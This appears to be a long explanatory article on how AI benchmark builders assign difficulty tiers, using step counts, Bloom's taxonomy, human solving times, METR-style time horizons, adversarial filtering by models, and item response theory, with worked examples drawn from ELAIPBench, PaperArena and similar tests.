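- Level 3 questions can need any number of steps and tools.

The counts come from what people did when they wrote and answered the questions. One Level 1 question asks how many patients enrolled in a particular clinical trial, according to a US government website. The levels aren't strict, since a question with fewer than ten steps could still be Level 3 if it involved complicated web browsing. In 2023, GPT-4 with tools scored no more than 30% on Level 1 and 0% on Level 3, while people averaged 92% across all levels.

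A step has no fixed definition, as Mialon and colleagues acknowledge. Opening a website, searching it and reading the result could count as one step or three. *SCOPE* (2025), which uses GAIA to test a method for improving agents, describes Level 1 as one or two steps and Level 2 as three to five, about half the original numbers. An agent can also skip steps that a person needed. GPT-4 answered some GAIA questions without browsing because it had memorized the facts that people had looked up.

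### Ladders based on kinds of thinking

Some test builders classify questions by the kind of thinking they require, often using Bloom's taxonomy. The educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom and colleagues published this classification of learning goals in 1956, and a 2001 revision gave it the six levels that are common today. For the invented paper about discarding training pictures, a ladder could look like this:

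| Level | Question |
|---|---|
| Remember | What accuracy did the large network reach on the chosen half? |
| Understand | What does it mean if a picture's label changed often? |
| Apply | Given the label changes for ten pictures, which five would the method keep? |
| Analyze | Why does the paper also include training on a random half? |
| Evaluate | If each network was trained only once, is a lead of four points convincing? |
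| Create | Design an experiment to find out how long the small network should train. |

This ladder helps a test builder avoid writing only lookup questions. But its levels describe kinds of thinking, which don't always get harder toward the top. The "apply" question only requires sorting ten numbers. A "remember" question about a setting buried in the appendix could be harder. An agent might answer the "create" question with a generic plan to try several lengths and compare them.

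The right level also depends on the paper and the reader. If the paper states outright why it includes the random half, the "analyze" question only requires looking up the answer. If an agent learned the answer from a blog post during training, it only has to remember that answer. The label describes the thinking the question's author had in mind, and a correct answer doesn't show that the agent did that thinking.

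### When one step is the hard one

Some evidence supports the assumption that more steps make a task harder. On GAIA, people took longer to answer questions with more steps, though the number of different tools made less difference. On PaperArena, accuracy fell as the shortest sufficient chain got longer.

But steps aren't equally difficult. If an agent has to get k steps right and can't recover from a mistake, its chance of success is

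P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

where each p is the chance of getting one step right, given that the earlier ones went well. Ten steps at 99% each give a 90% chance of success. A single step at 30% gives 30%. A task made up only of 99% steps would need about 120 of them to be that hard.

In practice, agents can often recover from a mistake, but only if they notice it. On AutoExperiment, the first attempt crashed 69% of the time. After debugging, 29% of runs recovered to working code and 19% ended with correct code. An agent can see from a crash that something is wrong, so a bad decision that produces no error message is more dangerous, even if it is the only difficult step in a long task.

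Nadgir and colleagues describe a CORE-Bench task on drug sensitivity in which GPT-5.4 completed the installation and ran the code, which produced four scores. It then misread which score the question asked for and reported the wrong one, and that one mistake made the rest of its work useless. In *NatureBench*, where agents must find their own way to match a published result, the most common cause of failure was also a single decision, the choice of method. For the invented paper, the hard step is choosing how long to train the small network. This takes one line of code, and an agent that chose a wrong value would still get a working program and a plausible accuracy.

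Planning can also make a question difficult. When Wang and colleagues gave a single agent the shortest sufficient chain of tools before it started, the agent outperformed the system with a manager and several workers. Part of the difficulty of the longer questions was therefore deciding what to do, which a count of operations doesn't measure. Even with the plan, the agent used its tools less efficiently on longer chains, so carrying out the steps was difficult too.

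Counting the steps agents actually take is even less reliable. Among the single agents on PaperArena, Kimi K2 took the most steps per question, 12.9, and had the lowest score, 22%. Gemini 2.5 Pro took 9.8 steps and scored 36%. Agents ran code more than five times as often as the questions required, which suggests a lot of trial and error. A run can also be short because the agent made a mistake. On a CORE-Bench task about heart measurements, GPT-5.4 failed after 8 messages in one scaffold because it missed the right script and took an answer from an unrelated file. It passed in two other scaffolds, after 35 and 56 messages.

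### PaperBench's unplanned ladder

PaperBench has no difficulty tiers, but its three types of leaf can be roughly ordered from least to most demanding: Code Development, Execution and Result Match. Agents' scores fell steeply in that order. This makes sense because a matching result usually depends on correct code and a successful run, so the demands accumulate as they do on AutoExperiment.

The leaves that are hardest for agents are the easiest to judge. The judge agreed with people most often on results, where agents do worst, and least often on code, where they do best.

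That is a useful property for a top tier, because a rare success there is worth checking carefully. Mialon and colleagues designed GAIA's questions to have this property, and compare them to proof-of-work puzzles, which take a computer a lot of effort to solve but are easy to verify. On PaperBench's lowest level, by contrast, a high score could partly reflect the judge's mistakes.

PaperArena's hard tier lacks this advantage because most of its questions call for open-ended answers that a judge has to interpret. The judge, GPT-4o, still agreed with people on 98.5% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers to the 200 questions that the PhD candidates also attempted. Comparing a few sentences with a reference answer is much easier than grading a code repository.

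## Difficulty set by how people perform

A test builder can give tasks to people and sort them by how well people do on them, rather than predict how demanding each task will be. *ELAIPBENCH* (Dai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) did this for 403 multiple-choice questions about 137 papers on artificial intelligence.

### Paying people to write hard questions

The test's 20 annotators had all published at least one paper, and each worked in one of three roles. Ten question writers chose papers they knew thoroughly, wrote questions with four options, and copied the passages that supported the answer. Three inexpensive language models, including GPT-4o mini, then tried each question. If any model answered correctly, the writer had to make the question harder. At first, 67% of the questions had to be made harder.

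Four evidence verifiers then tried to answer the question from the writer's passages. In 38% of cases, the question failed this check the first time, and the writer had to revise it or the evidence.

Finally, one of six answer verifiers got the question and the paper without the marked passages, while a timer ran. The outcome decided both the tier and the bonuses:

| Tier | What the answer verifier did | Questions | Writer's bonus | Verifier's bonus |
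|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Answered correctly within 20 minutes | 85 | None | 30 yuan (about $4) |
| Moderate | Answered correctly after more than 20 minutes | 109 | 30 yuan | None |
| Hard | Answered wrongly | 209 | 60 yuan | None |

The bonuses discourage trivial questions. But a writer earns the most from a question that one expert answers correctly from selected passages and another gets wrong when given the whole paper. This can happen because the right passages are hard to find, or because they support the writer's answer while the rest of the paper casts doubt on it.

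### Human scores that could not have been different

Dai and colleagues list human accuracy as 100% on easy and moderate questions and 0% on hard ones. The same human answers set the tiers, so no other result was possible. Dai and colleagues also report that no model beat the experts on easy or moderate questions, but no model could have scored above 100%. On the hard tier, a model could beat the experts by getting a single question right.

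The overall human score is the share of questions in the first two tiers:

(85 + 109) / 403 = 48.14%

The paper's introduction describes this as accuracy "within 20 minutes", but the 109 moderate answers all took longer. Within 20 minutes, the verifiers answered 85 of 403 questions correctly (21.1%), while the best model, DeepSeek-V3, scored 39.95%. The claim that models are far behind people therefore depends on giving people more than 20 minutes.

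The next table shows some of the models' results. Except for the last model, they gave only an answer, without writing out any reasoning.

| Model | Easy | Moderate | Hard questions right, out of 209 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 69.4% | 77.1% | 0 | 35.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.0% | 79.8% | 1 | 38.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.9% | 78.9% | 2 | 40.0% |
| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 74.3% | 2 | 38.7% |
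| GPT-5 with reasoning | 83.5% | 70.6% | 2 | 37.2% |

### Far worse than guessing

A model with 8 billion parameters and GPT-5 score nearly the same on the hard tier. Dai and colleagues tested 21 setups: seven models answering directly, the same seven told to think step by step, and seven reasoning models. Each got 0, 1 or 2 hard questions right.

Random guessing would do much better. The human scores for each question format imply that 38 of the hard questions have one correct option and 171 have several. A guesser has a 1 in 4 chance on the first kind. For the second kind, the prompt tells the model that two or three of the four options are correct. That leaves six possible pairs and four possible triples, so the chance is 1 in 10. The expected number of correct guesses is

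38 × 1/4 + 171 × 1/10 = 26.6

or 12.7% of the tier. A random guesser would get two or fewer right only about once in seven billion tries. Even a guesser who didn't know how many options to pick would average about 21.

A model that couldn't answer these questions should score about as well as random guessing. The models scored so far below chance that they must have kept choosing particular answers that the answer key marks as wrong.

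### Possible reasons for the collapse

Tempting wrong options (strong distractors) could have this effect. The guidelines for question writers called for partial truths and misleading phrasing. In the paper's opening example, one option may well be true but counts as wrong because the source paper doesn't support it. Such an option could mislead both a hurried expert and a language model. But the same guidelines applied to every question, and the models that answered directly got about 80% of the easy questions and 76% of the moderate ones. For distractors to explain the effect, they would have to mislead nearly every model on nearly every hard question, but only occasionally on the rest.

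Screening out questions that models could answer probably made the whole test harder. It also left a larger share of questions with wrong answer keys, since models that answered those questions correctly were marked wrong. But all 403 questions went through the screening before a verifier assigned their tiers, and Qwen3-8B still answered 74% of the easy and moderate ones correctly, so the screening can't explain the difference between those tiers and the hard one.

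Wrong answer keys fit the pattern better. If a key is wrong, a verifier who understands the paper will disagree with it, and so will a good model. The verifier's disagreement puts the question in the hard tier. The paper's appendix contains at least two doubtful keys, though it doesn't give those questions' tiers. One question asks which approach "most effectively" reduces the harm from bad search results in a system that looks up documents before answering. The key lists two approaches, one that combines the model's own knowledge with the documents and resolves conflicts between them, and another that uses the documents only as a check and doesn't integrate conflicting information. A reader could reasonably reject the second. Another question asks for the best summary of a paper's dataset construction, model evaluation and discussion of limitations, but the option marked correct covers only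 the dataset.

Wrong answer keys could explain the scores only if almost all 209 were wrong, which is hard to believe because an evidence verifier had to reach the answer in each key. Randomly scrambled keys wouldn't explain the scores either, because the models would then score about the same as guessing.

The result is even stranger because each question had only one verifier. People misread options and run out of patience, so some questions should have landed in the hard tier by accident. If one in ten did, that would be about 21 questions. DeepSeek-V3 answered 82% of the easy and moderate questions correctly, so it should have got about 17 of those 21 right, but it got only two right in the entire tier. Taken at face value, this means the verifiers almost never made a careless mistake.

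Distractors and wrong answer keys probably both contribute, but neither easily explains such a sharp boundary. A scoring error could explain it, as could an undocumented step that linked the tier labels to the models' answers. The paper does contain a bookkeeping error. It lists 220 questions about language processing, but its scores on them correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 205.

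The best check would be to have several experts answer a sample of the hard questions again, with plenty of time and without seeing the key. If they agreed with the key, the distractors would be the likely cause of the models' errors. If they chose the same answers as the models, the key would probably be wrong. Until someone does this, the hard tier is poor evidence of what models fail to understand. The hard tier also accounts for most of the low overall scores, since DeepSeek-V3's score more than doubles without it.

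### Twenty minutes with a paper

The line between easy and moderate has a different problem, because the time a person takes to answer a question includes the time spent reading the paper. Papers in ELAIPBench average about 15,000 tokens, or roughly 11,000 words, which takes about 45 minutes to read at an ordinary pace and longer for technical prose. A verifier who answered within 20 minutes must therefore have skimmed, searched for the right passage, or already known something about the work.

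One question on the invented paper about discarding training pictures concerns counting label changes only after the small network has settled on its labels. The question requires the same reasoning from everyone, but the time it takes depends on what they already know. Someone who had just read the paper might need six minutes to answer it. Someone in the same field who hadn't read it might need another 16 minutes to find out how the method works, which would move the question from easy to moderate. A chemist might need an hour to learn what a training pass is.

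The order of the questions could matter too. ELAIPBench has about three questions per paper, and Dai and colleagues don't explain how they assigned them. If one verifier answered all three in a row, the first would take longest because its time would include most of the reading. Letting people read the paper before the timer starts would reduce this problem, but wouldn't remove differences in background knowledge.

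A language model can process the whole paper in seconds, so much of what slows a person down may not make a question harder for the model. The direct answers support this, since the seven models' average scores on easy and moderate questions differed by only about four points. When the same models had to reason step by step, their average stayed at 80% on easy questions but fell to 51% on moderate ones. Dai and colleagues examined 30 wrong answers from setups that used reasoning and found that in over half, the model had reached the right answer and then changed it while checking. The reasoning models also had a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer, which may have cut some answers off.

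### Measuring difficulty in human hours

METR, the nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates task difficulty on a continuous scale of human working time. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a person needs for tasks that an agent completes with a 50% success rate. The agent usually finishes such tasks several times faster than a person, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that it works for two hours.

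METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* takes its human times from hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average. They are asked to work as quickly as possible and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which reduces the influence of one very slow person. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours.

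METR then runs each agent about six times per task and fits a curve to the results. For an agent's chance of success p on a task that takes a person t minutes, the curve is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here α reflects the agent's ability, and β determines how quickly its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the value of t at which p is 50%. If an agent has a horizon of one hour and a β of 0.6, its predicted success rate is 35% on two-hour tasks and 23% on four-hour tasks.

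METR times people who are new to the task, such as a freelancer or a recent hire, because someone who already knows the project would finish much sooner. This makes the times more consistent, but times for papers can still vary because two people who are new to a paper may differ greatly in how much they know about its field.

In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update that November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the leading models' time horizon had doubled every four months on METR's original plot, and that the update adds tasks that would take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones.

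### How well human time predicts success

The curve describes averages and is much less informative about any single task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so something other than length decided most of these outcomes.

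*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) compared how long 228 METR tasks take people with how difficult they are for AI. It estimated difficulty from which of 26 AI systems completed each task. Longer tasks were generally harder, but difficulty hardly changed with length between about two and 30 minutes. An agent whose time horizon rises from three minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to five hours, although both increases are tenfold.

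ELAIPBench's 20-minute cut-off falls inside that flat stretch. METR's tasks mostly involve software, so questions about papers may behave differently, but the small gap between the easy and moderate tiers fits the same pattern. Nguyen and Fithian also cite studies of video understanding and of economically useful tasks in which human time predicted AI success poorly. Anyone who sorts paper questions by how long people take should first check that the slower ones are harder for agents.

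When tasks are grouped by how long they take people, a model's score in one group may also reflect the subject of the tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original set had few tasks of two to four hours, and that most of those were cybersecurity contests. A model with little cybersecurity training could do badly on them even if it had no general trouble with longer tasks.

Human times are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every assumption tested, but the horizons changed much more. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, because people who give up would probably have needed longer than those who finished. A systematic timing error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons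 by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

An error that multiplies all the times by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate, so the trend holds. But it can change which side of a fixed cut-off a question falls on. If a different group of readers took 2.3 times as long, a question that took nine minutes would take almost 21 and move from easy to moderate.

The method also needs tasks with a clear end point. Newsroom America reports that in part of the November update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Such tasks would be hard to rank by how long people take. For the invented paper, a person could spend ten minutes or a week designing an experiment to find the best length for the first training, and the quality of the design would matter more than the time.

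### OpenAI's research tasks by estimated hours

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) applies a similar scale to the work that its researchers give to coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates of how often agents completed tasks without human help:

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
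| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

As expected, agents succeeded less often on the longer tasks in both months. But the kind of task mattered more than its length. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. That is a difference of 54 points, compared with 11 between the two time bands in October.

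These tasks are real work, so agents can't solve them by remembering a public benchmark. But the agents did not get the same tasks in both months. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegated, so the rise from 23% to 46% may partly reflect a different mix of tasks. The definition of success also matters. In an earlier set of OpenAI results, described in eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

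An hour on OpenAI's scale also differs from an hour on METR's. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the longest tasks that models could complete 80% of the time. The estimate on METR's scale was 33 times the one from OpenAI's internal work. Naam derived the METR figure from a broader index of AI ability, so the exact ratio is doubtful. But a large gap is plausible because METR's tasks come with complete instructions and automatic scoring, and real research often has neither.

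### When experts estimate instead

Timing people becomes very expensive as tasks get longer. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. For similar reasons, PaperBench's comparison with people ended up covering only three papers.

Test builders therefore often ask an expert how long a task would take. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR used an expert's value for 29% of its tasks because it had no valid timings, for example when too few people succeeded. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, writes that METR has fewer long tasks than short ones and that their times are more often guessed. This is partly why the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, about 12 hours, had a 95% confidence interval as wide as 5.3 to 66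 hours.

Some developers use a language model to estimate how long a task would take a person. *WeirdML Time Horizons* does this for machine-learning tasks, estimating the hours a median AI researcher would need without AI help. METR let people use language models on some of its tasks, which would shorten their times, so the two sets of hours aren't directly comparable.

ELAIPBench provides indirect evidence of how well experts judge difficulty for other people. Its question writers knew the papers well and had a financial reason to make every question hard. Yet the answer verifiers got 48% of the questions right, including 21% within 20 minutes. Some writers may have settled for easier questions to save effort, so the result doesn't depend only on their judgment. But a writer who knows a paper well can easily forget which parts a new reader would struggle with.

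Experts seem better at ranking tasks by difficulty than at predicting exact results. PaperArena's expert labels put the tiers in the right order for both agents and people, but no one could have used them to predict the gap between agents' and people's scores on the hard tier.

Test builders have less reason to rely on estimates when the questions are about papers. If each answer takes 20 minutes, having three more people attempt all 403 ELAIPBench questions would take a combined 400 hours or so, an eighth of the time needed for those 50 long software tasks. Their results would show how often a question's tier depends on who answers it.

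## Difficulty set by which models fail

Running a language model on a question costs far less than timing a person, so many test builders sort questions by which models get them wrong. The simplest method, adversarial filtering, discards candidate questions that chosen models answer correctly and keeps the rest as the harder of two tiers.

### A mild filter and a strict one

SciDocBench, the set of research chores written by experts, uses a mild filter. Wu and colleagues gave each candidate question once to Kimi K2.5, ChatGPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, and dropped it only if all four answers were fully correct.

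The filter for ELAIPBench, the multiple-choice test on AI papers, is much stricter. Dai and colleagues accepted a question only if GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5-14B and GLM-4-Flash all got it wrong.

Luck affects both filters. If four models each answer a question correctly in 80% of attempts, all four will succeed in a single round 41% of the time (0.8⁴). SciDocBench's rule would drop the question in those cases and keep it in the other 59%.

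If three models guess at random on an ELAIPBench question with one correct option out of four, at least one model will be right 58% of the time (1 − 0.75³). If the correct answer is a pair or triple of options, there are ten possibilities, and at least one model will be right only 27% of the time. The filter therefore favors questions with several correct options, even if the models understand neither kind. This may partly explain why such questions make up 315 of the 403.

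### How filtering changes scores

Suppose a test builder has 100 candidate questions, 10 of which have a wrong answer key. Models A and B screen the questions, and model C only takes the finished test. Suppose also that no model ever gives the answer in a wrong key, and that each model answers a question the same way every time.

Screeners A and B have 45 correct answers in common. A alone correctly answers another 15 questions, and B alone another 10. C correctly answers 36 of the 45 questions that both screeners got right, 10 of the 25 that only one got right, and 4 of the 30 that neither got right.

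| | All candidates | Drop if both screeners are right | Drop if either screener is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions left | 100 | 55 | 30 |
| Share with a wrong key | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| Model A (screener) | 60% | 27% | 0% |
| Model B (screener) | 55% | 18% | 0% |
| Model C | 50% | 25% | 13% |

C scores lowest of the three models on the full set, but it ranks above B under the mild rule and first under the strict one. The mild rule removes 45 questions, all of which A and B answered correctly by definition, while C answered 9 of them incorrectly. All 10 faulty questions remain under both rules, so they make up a larger share of the test.

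In practice, a screener would score somewhat above zero under the strict rule, because some of its failures during screening were bad luck. But its score would still be too low compared with other models' scores.

Kimi K2.5 screened SciDocBench's questions and also took the test, so its score is probably a little too low. The three highest scorers weren't screeners, although they come from the same developers as the other three screeners. None of ELAIPBench's screeners took the finished test, but related models did. Among the seven models that answered directly, the four lowest scorers were GPT-4o and three Qwen3 models, all related to screeners. This fits the expected bias, but the evidence is weak because the seven scores span less than 5 points and the Qwen3 models are fairly small.

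Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions, also used a strict filter, which removed any question that one of the leading models could answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that a close review of 99 of the exam's physics questions found 16 with incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. Without a similar review of the discarded questions, nobody can tell how much of this error rate is due to the filter.

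SciDocBench has a sensible protection against faulty questions. If all four screeners fail a question, someone must independently confirm that the papers contain enough evidence, the reference answer is stable and the required output is clear. In the invented example, checking the 30 questions that both screeners failed would uncover all 10 wrong answer keys.

### Estimating difficulty and ability together

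Counting failures can mislead when different models attempt different questions. A question that three weak models fail may be easier than one that two out of three strong models fail. Item response theory (IRT), which comes from educational testing, deals with this by estimating the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers at the same time. In a common version, the chance that an agent answers a question correctly is

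P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − β)))

Here θ (theta) is the agent's ability and β (beta) is the question's difficulty, both on the same scale. If they are equal, the agent has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and that chance rises as θ increases relative to β.

The third quantity, a, is the question's discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. When a is high, the question separates agents just below its difficulty from those just above it. When a is close to zero, strong and weak agents do about equally well, perhaps because everyone is guessing. When a is negative, stronger agents do worse, which often indicates a wrong answer key.

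Two questions about the invented paper on discarding training pictures show how the estimation works. Question 1 asks why the paper includes training on a random half of the pictures. Question 2 asks what accuracy the method would reach if it counted label changes only after the small network had settled on its labels. Two agents try each question many times, with these success rates:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 |
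|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 88% | 50% |
| Agent B | 50% | 12% |

Rearranging the formula gives

log(P / (1 − P)) = a(θ − β)

where log is the natural logarithm. The left side, called the log-odds, is about 2 for a success rate of 88%, 0 for 50% and −2 for 12%.

We first assume that a is 1 for both questions. Agent A's log-odds are 2 higher than agent B's on each question, so A's ability is 2 higher. Both agents' log-odds fall by 2 from question 1 to question 2, so question 2 is harder by 2.

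The results determine only these differences, because adding the same number to every θ and β would not change any prediction. Testers therefore have to choose a zero point. If they set the average difficulty to 0, question 1 has a β of −1 and question 2 has a β of 1, while agent A has a θ of 1 and agent B has a θ of −1. These values reproduce the table. For agent A on question 1, for example, the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−2)) = 88%.

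Suppose instead that agent B succeeded on question 2 only 2% of the time. Its log-odds would be about −4, and the gap between the agents on that question would be 4 instead of 2. If a stays at 1 for question 1, it has to be 2 for question 2, so question 2 would separate the agents more sharply.

Most benchmarks have only one or a few attempts per agent and question, so a computer searches for the values that make the whole table of right and wrong answers most probable. This can fail on small tables. For instance, if an agent answers every question correctly, its best-fitting ability is infinite. Many methods avoid this by starting from an assumption about which values are plausible.

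### PaperArena's check of its labels

PaperArena, whose questions can require several papers and tools, uses IRT to check the experts' easy, medium and hard labels. Wang and colleagues recorded whether each agent answered each question correctly, then estimated θ and β with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many sets of values, more often ones that fit the results well. The estimated difficulties rose from easy to medium to hard questions, with a clearly separate peak for each label.

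This is good evidence that the labels put the tiers in the right order for these agents, but it adds little information beyond the tiers' average scores. If every agent answers every question and all questions have the same discrimination a, IRT ranks questions exactly as their success rates do. IRT is more useful when agents have answered different questions or when questions differ in how well they separate agents.

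The results for individual questions are more informative. Some questions labeled medium were unexpectedly hard for the agents. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a gap between what people expect to be simple and what agents can do. That is plausible, but a wrong reference answer or a tool that can't read a particular figure would produce the same pattern. Three PhD candidates also answered part of the test. If they got these questions right, the reference answers are probably correct and the difficulty is probably specific to agents.

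### What a few similar models can show

The precision of a difficulty estimate depends on how many agents attempted the question. If a is 1 and each of n agents has about a 50% chance, the standard error of β is roughly

2 / √n

PaperArena tested nine models in two workflows, so at most 18 agents. With that many, the standard error of β is about 0.47, so a question with an estimated β of 0 could easily have a true value from −0.9 to 0.9. That is precise enough to tell a very easy question from a very hard one, and averages over a whole tier are much more reliable. But the results can't rank two questions of similar difficulty, and estimates of each question's discrimination are even less precise.

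The formula also assumes that the agents' errors are independent, apart from the effects of ability and difficulty. The same model in two workflows will often make the same mistake, so 18 agents provide less information than 18 independent ones would. Models from the same developer also tend to make the same mistakes because they share much of their training.

If every model fails a question, IRT can't determine how hard it is. The question could be slightly too hard for these models, far too hard, or impossible because its answer key is wrong. ELAIPBench's hard tier is close to this case, since models got almost nothing right.

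Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used far more data in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They collected published Open LLM Leaderboard results for six sets of questions, with between 4,354 and 5,870 models per set, and fitted the version of IRT in which a is the same for every question. They then split each set into ten equal groups by difficulty and tested Qwen3 models that were not used in the estimates. Accuracy fell steadily from the easiest group to the hardest, so the order held for at least one newer family of models. Few benchmarks about papers will ever have results from thousands of models, because a single agent run can cost hundreds of dollars.

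### Questions that are easy for people

Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, released on November 24, 2026, was designed to collect questions that people find easy and models get wrong. It has 544 prompts in 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. In one, the model has to give the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) screened its original questions in May and June with five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model attempted each question four times, and a question qualified if any of the 20 attempts failed. This filter is even milder than SciDocBench's. A question that models have a 97% chance of getting right on each attempt would still have a 46% chance of qualifying (1 − 0.97²⁰).

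The questions also had to be easy to explain and solvable without special knowledge. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that at least three of four independent raters answered each original question correctly, and the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt.

By November, the top five models averaged between 96% and 98% on a single attempt, with GPT-6.2 Astra the highest at 97.8%. By this measure, the questions are now at least as easy for the best models as for an individual rater, although the comparison is rough because the models' scores include the variants.

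Kelly and colleagues also use a much stricter measure, which gives credit for a family only if the model answers all four prompts correctly in four attempts each. The top five models averaged 85.8%, and the weakest of the 18 scored 18.6%.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4%. If its errors were spread randomly over all the prompts, it would have got 16 answers in a row right only about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). Its errors must therefore be concentrated in certain families that are consistently harder for it.

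Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. This matters for tests about papers because many of their questions depend on figures. In SciDocBench, Claude Opus 5 misread a value on a logarithmic plot. A person might rate a question about that plot as easy and one about the paper's argument as hard, while a model might find the question about the argument easier.

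### Comparing human and model difficulty

Difficulty labels assigned by people are often a poor guide to what models find hard. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) makes this point about several well-known tests, including MATH, a set of competition problems that people sorted into five difficulty levels.

Kordi and colleagues used rank correlation to compare their model-based estimates with signs that people often use to judge difficulty. A correlation of 1 means the two measures put the questions in the same order, and 0 means no relationship. The number of reasoning steps correlated with model difficulty at 0.49 on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but at −0.08 on MATH. Answer length correlated at 0.56 on MATH and −0.28 on MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects. On a set of school science questions, the level in Bloom's taxonomy had only a weak positive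 correlation with model difficulty.

These results are evidence against setting difficulty tiers by number of steps or kind of thinking without testing the tiers on models. They are weaker evidence that people and models find different questions hard, because step counts and expert labels may also predict human performance poorly.

*RIDE* (2025) found a similarly weak relationship for mathematics problems. Difficulty estimated from 35 models' responses had a rank correlation of 0.34 with human ratings. The correlation was 0.28 with only Qwen models.

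Models don't reliably predict how hard a question is for people. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), models rated the difficulty of exam questions without seeing any students' results. The rank correlation with the real difficulty was 0.34 for GPT-5's ratings and 0.44 for those of the older GPT-4.1. The models agreed with each other more than with the students' results, so agreement among models is poor evidence that a rating is right for people.

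In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained a simple formula, called a linear probe, to predict a problem's difficulty from a model's internal activity as it read the problem. They did this for 60 models, using problems from Easy2Hard-Bench, a collection with difficulty scores. The scores are based on human performance for the mathematics competition problems and on language model performance for the GSM8K word problems.

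The best probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human-based scores for competition problems and 0.58 with the model-based scores for word problems. When Lugoloobi and Russell trained a small model further in mathematics, the human-based probe became more accurate as the model improved, while the model-based probe became less accurate. They conclude that human-based scores are a more stable guide, and that model-based scores become misaligned as models improve.

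The comparison has a serious weakness because the human and model scores are for different problems. Competition problems range from fairly simple to very hard, while school word problems are much more alike in difficulty and so harder to rank. A fair comparison would need both scores for the same problems. The result also concerns what can be inferred from a model's internal activity, not which problems the model gets wrong. A model can contain a good estimate of how hard people find a problem and still solve it easily.

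By contrast, Kordi and colleagues' test on Qwen3 found that the model-based order remained useful for newer models. Both findings can be true if large groups of questions keep their order while many individual questions change position.

### Why the tiers expire

Any tier made up of questions models fail will get easier as models improve. Early scores on Humanity's Last Exam were 2.7% for GPT-4o, 4.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 8% for o1. By February 2026, according to Texas A&M (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 40% to 50%. A label such as "too hard for leading models" was no longer true of many of the same questions.

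For example, suppose testers call a question hard if agents succeed less than half the time on average. Agents A and B average 31% on question 2 about the invented paper, so it counts as hard. Then a new agent, C, with a θ of 3, replaces B. If a is 1, C succeeds on it 88% of the time, so the average rises to 69% and the question no longer counts as hard.

Its β is still 1, however, and it is harder than question 1, on which C succeeds 98% of the time. A difficulty estimate can therefore stay valid after a label based on success rates has gone out of date. But C's success rates on the two questions differ by only 10 points, compared with 38 for A, so testers would need many more attempts to detect the difference.

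The difficulty estimates stop being valid when a change helps agents much more with some questions than with others. For example, new models may have seen the answer to one question during training, or a better file reader may make all the questions about figures easy. The questions' order of difficulty then changes, and a single ability value for each agent can't account for that.

### Re-estimating on shared questions

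Testers can update their estimates by giving old and new agents some of the same questions. Suppose they analyze each group of agents separately and set the group's average ability to 0. The shared questions have an average β of 0.5 in the old analysis and −1.5 in the new one. If the questions' difficulty hasn't changed, the new agents' average ability must be 2 higher. Adding 2 to every new estimate puts both groups on the same scale, so a new question with an estimated β of −0.5 would be at 1.5 on the old scale.

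The shared questions can also reveal leaked answers. If one question's difficulty fell from 1 to −3 while the others fell by about 2, the correction would still leave it about 2 below its original value. Testers should then check whether its answer has appeared online, and leave that question out when they calculate the shift.

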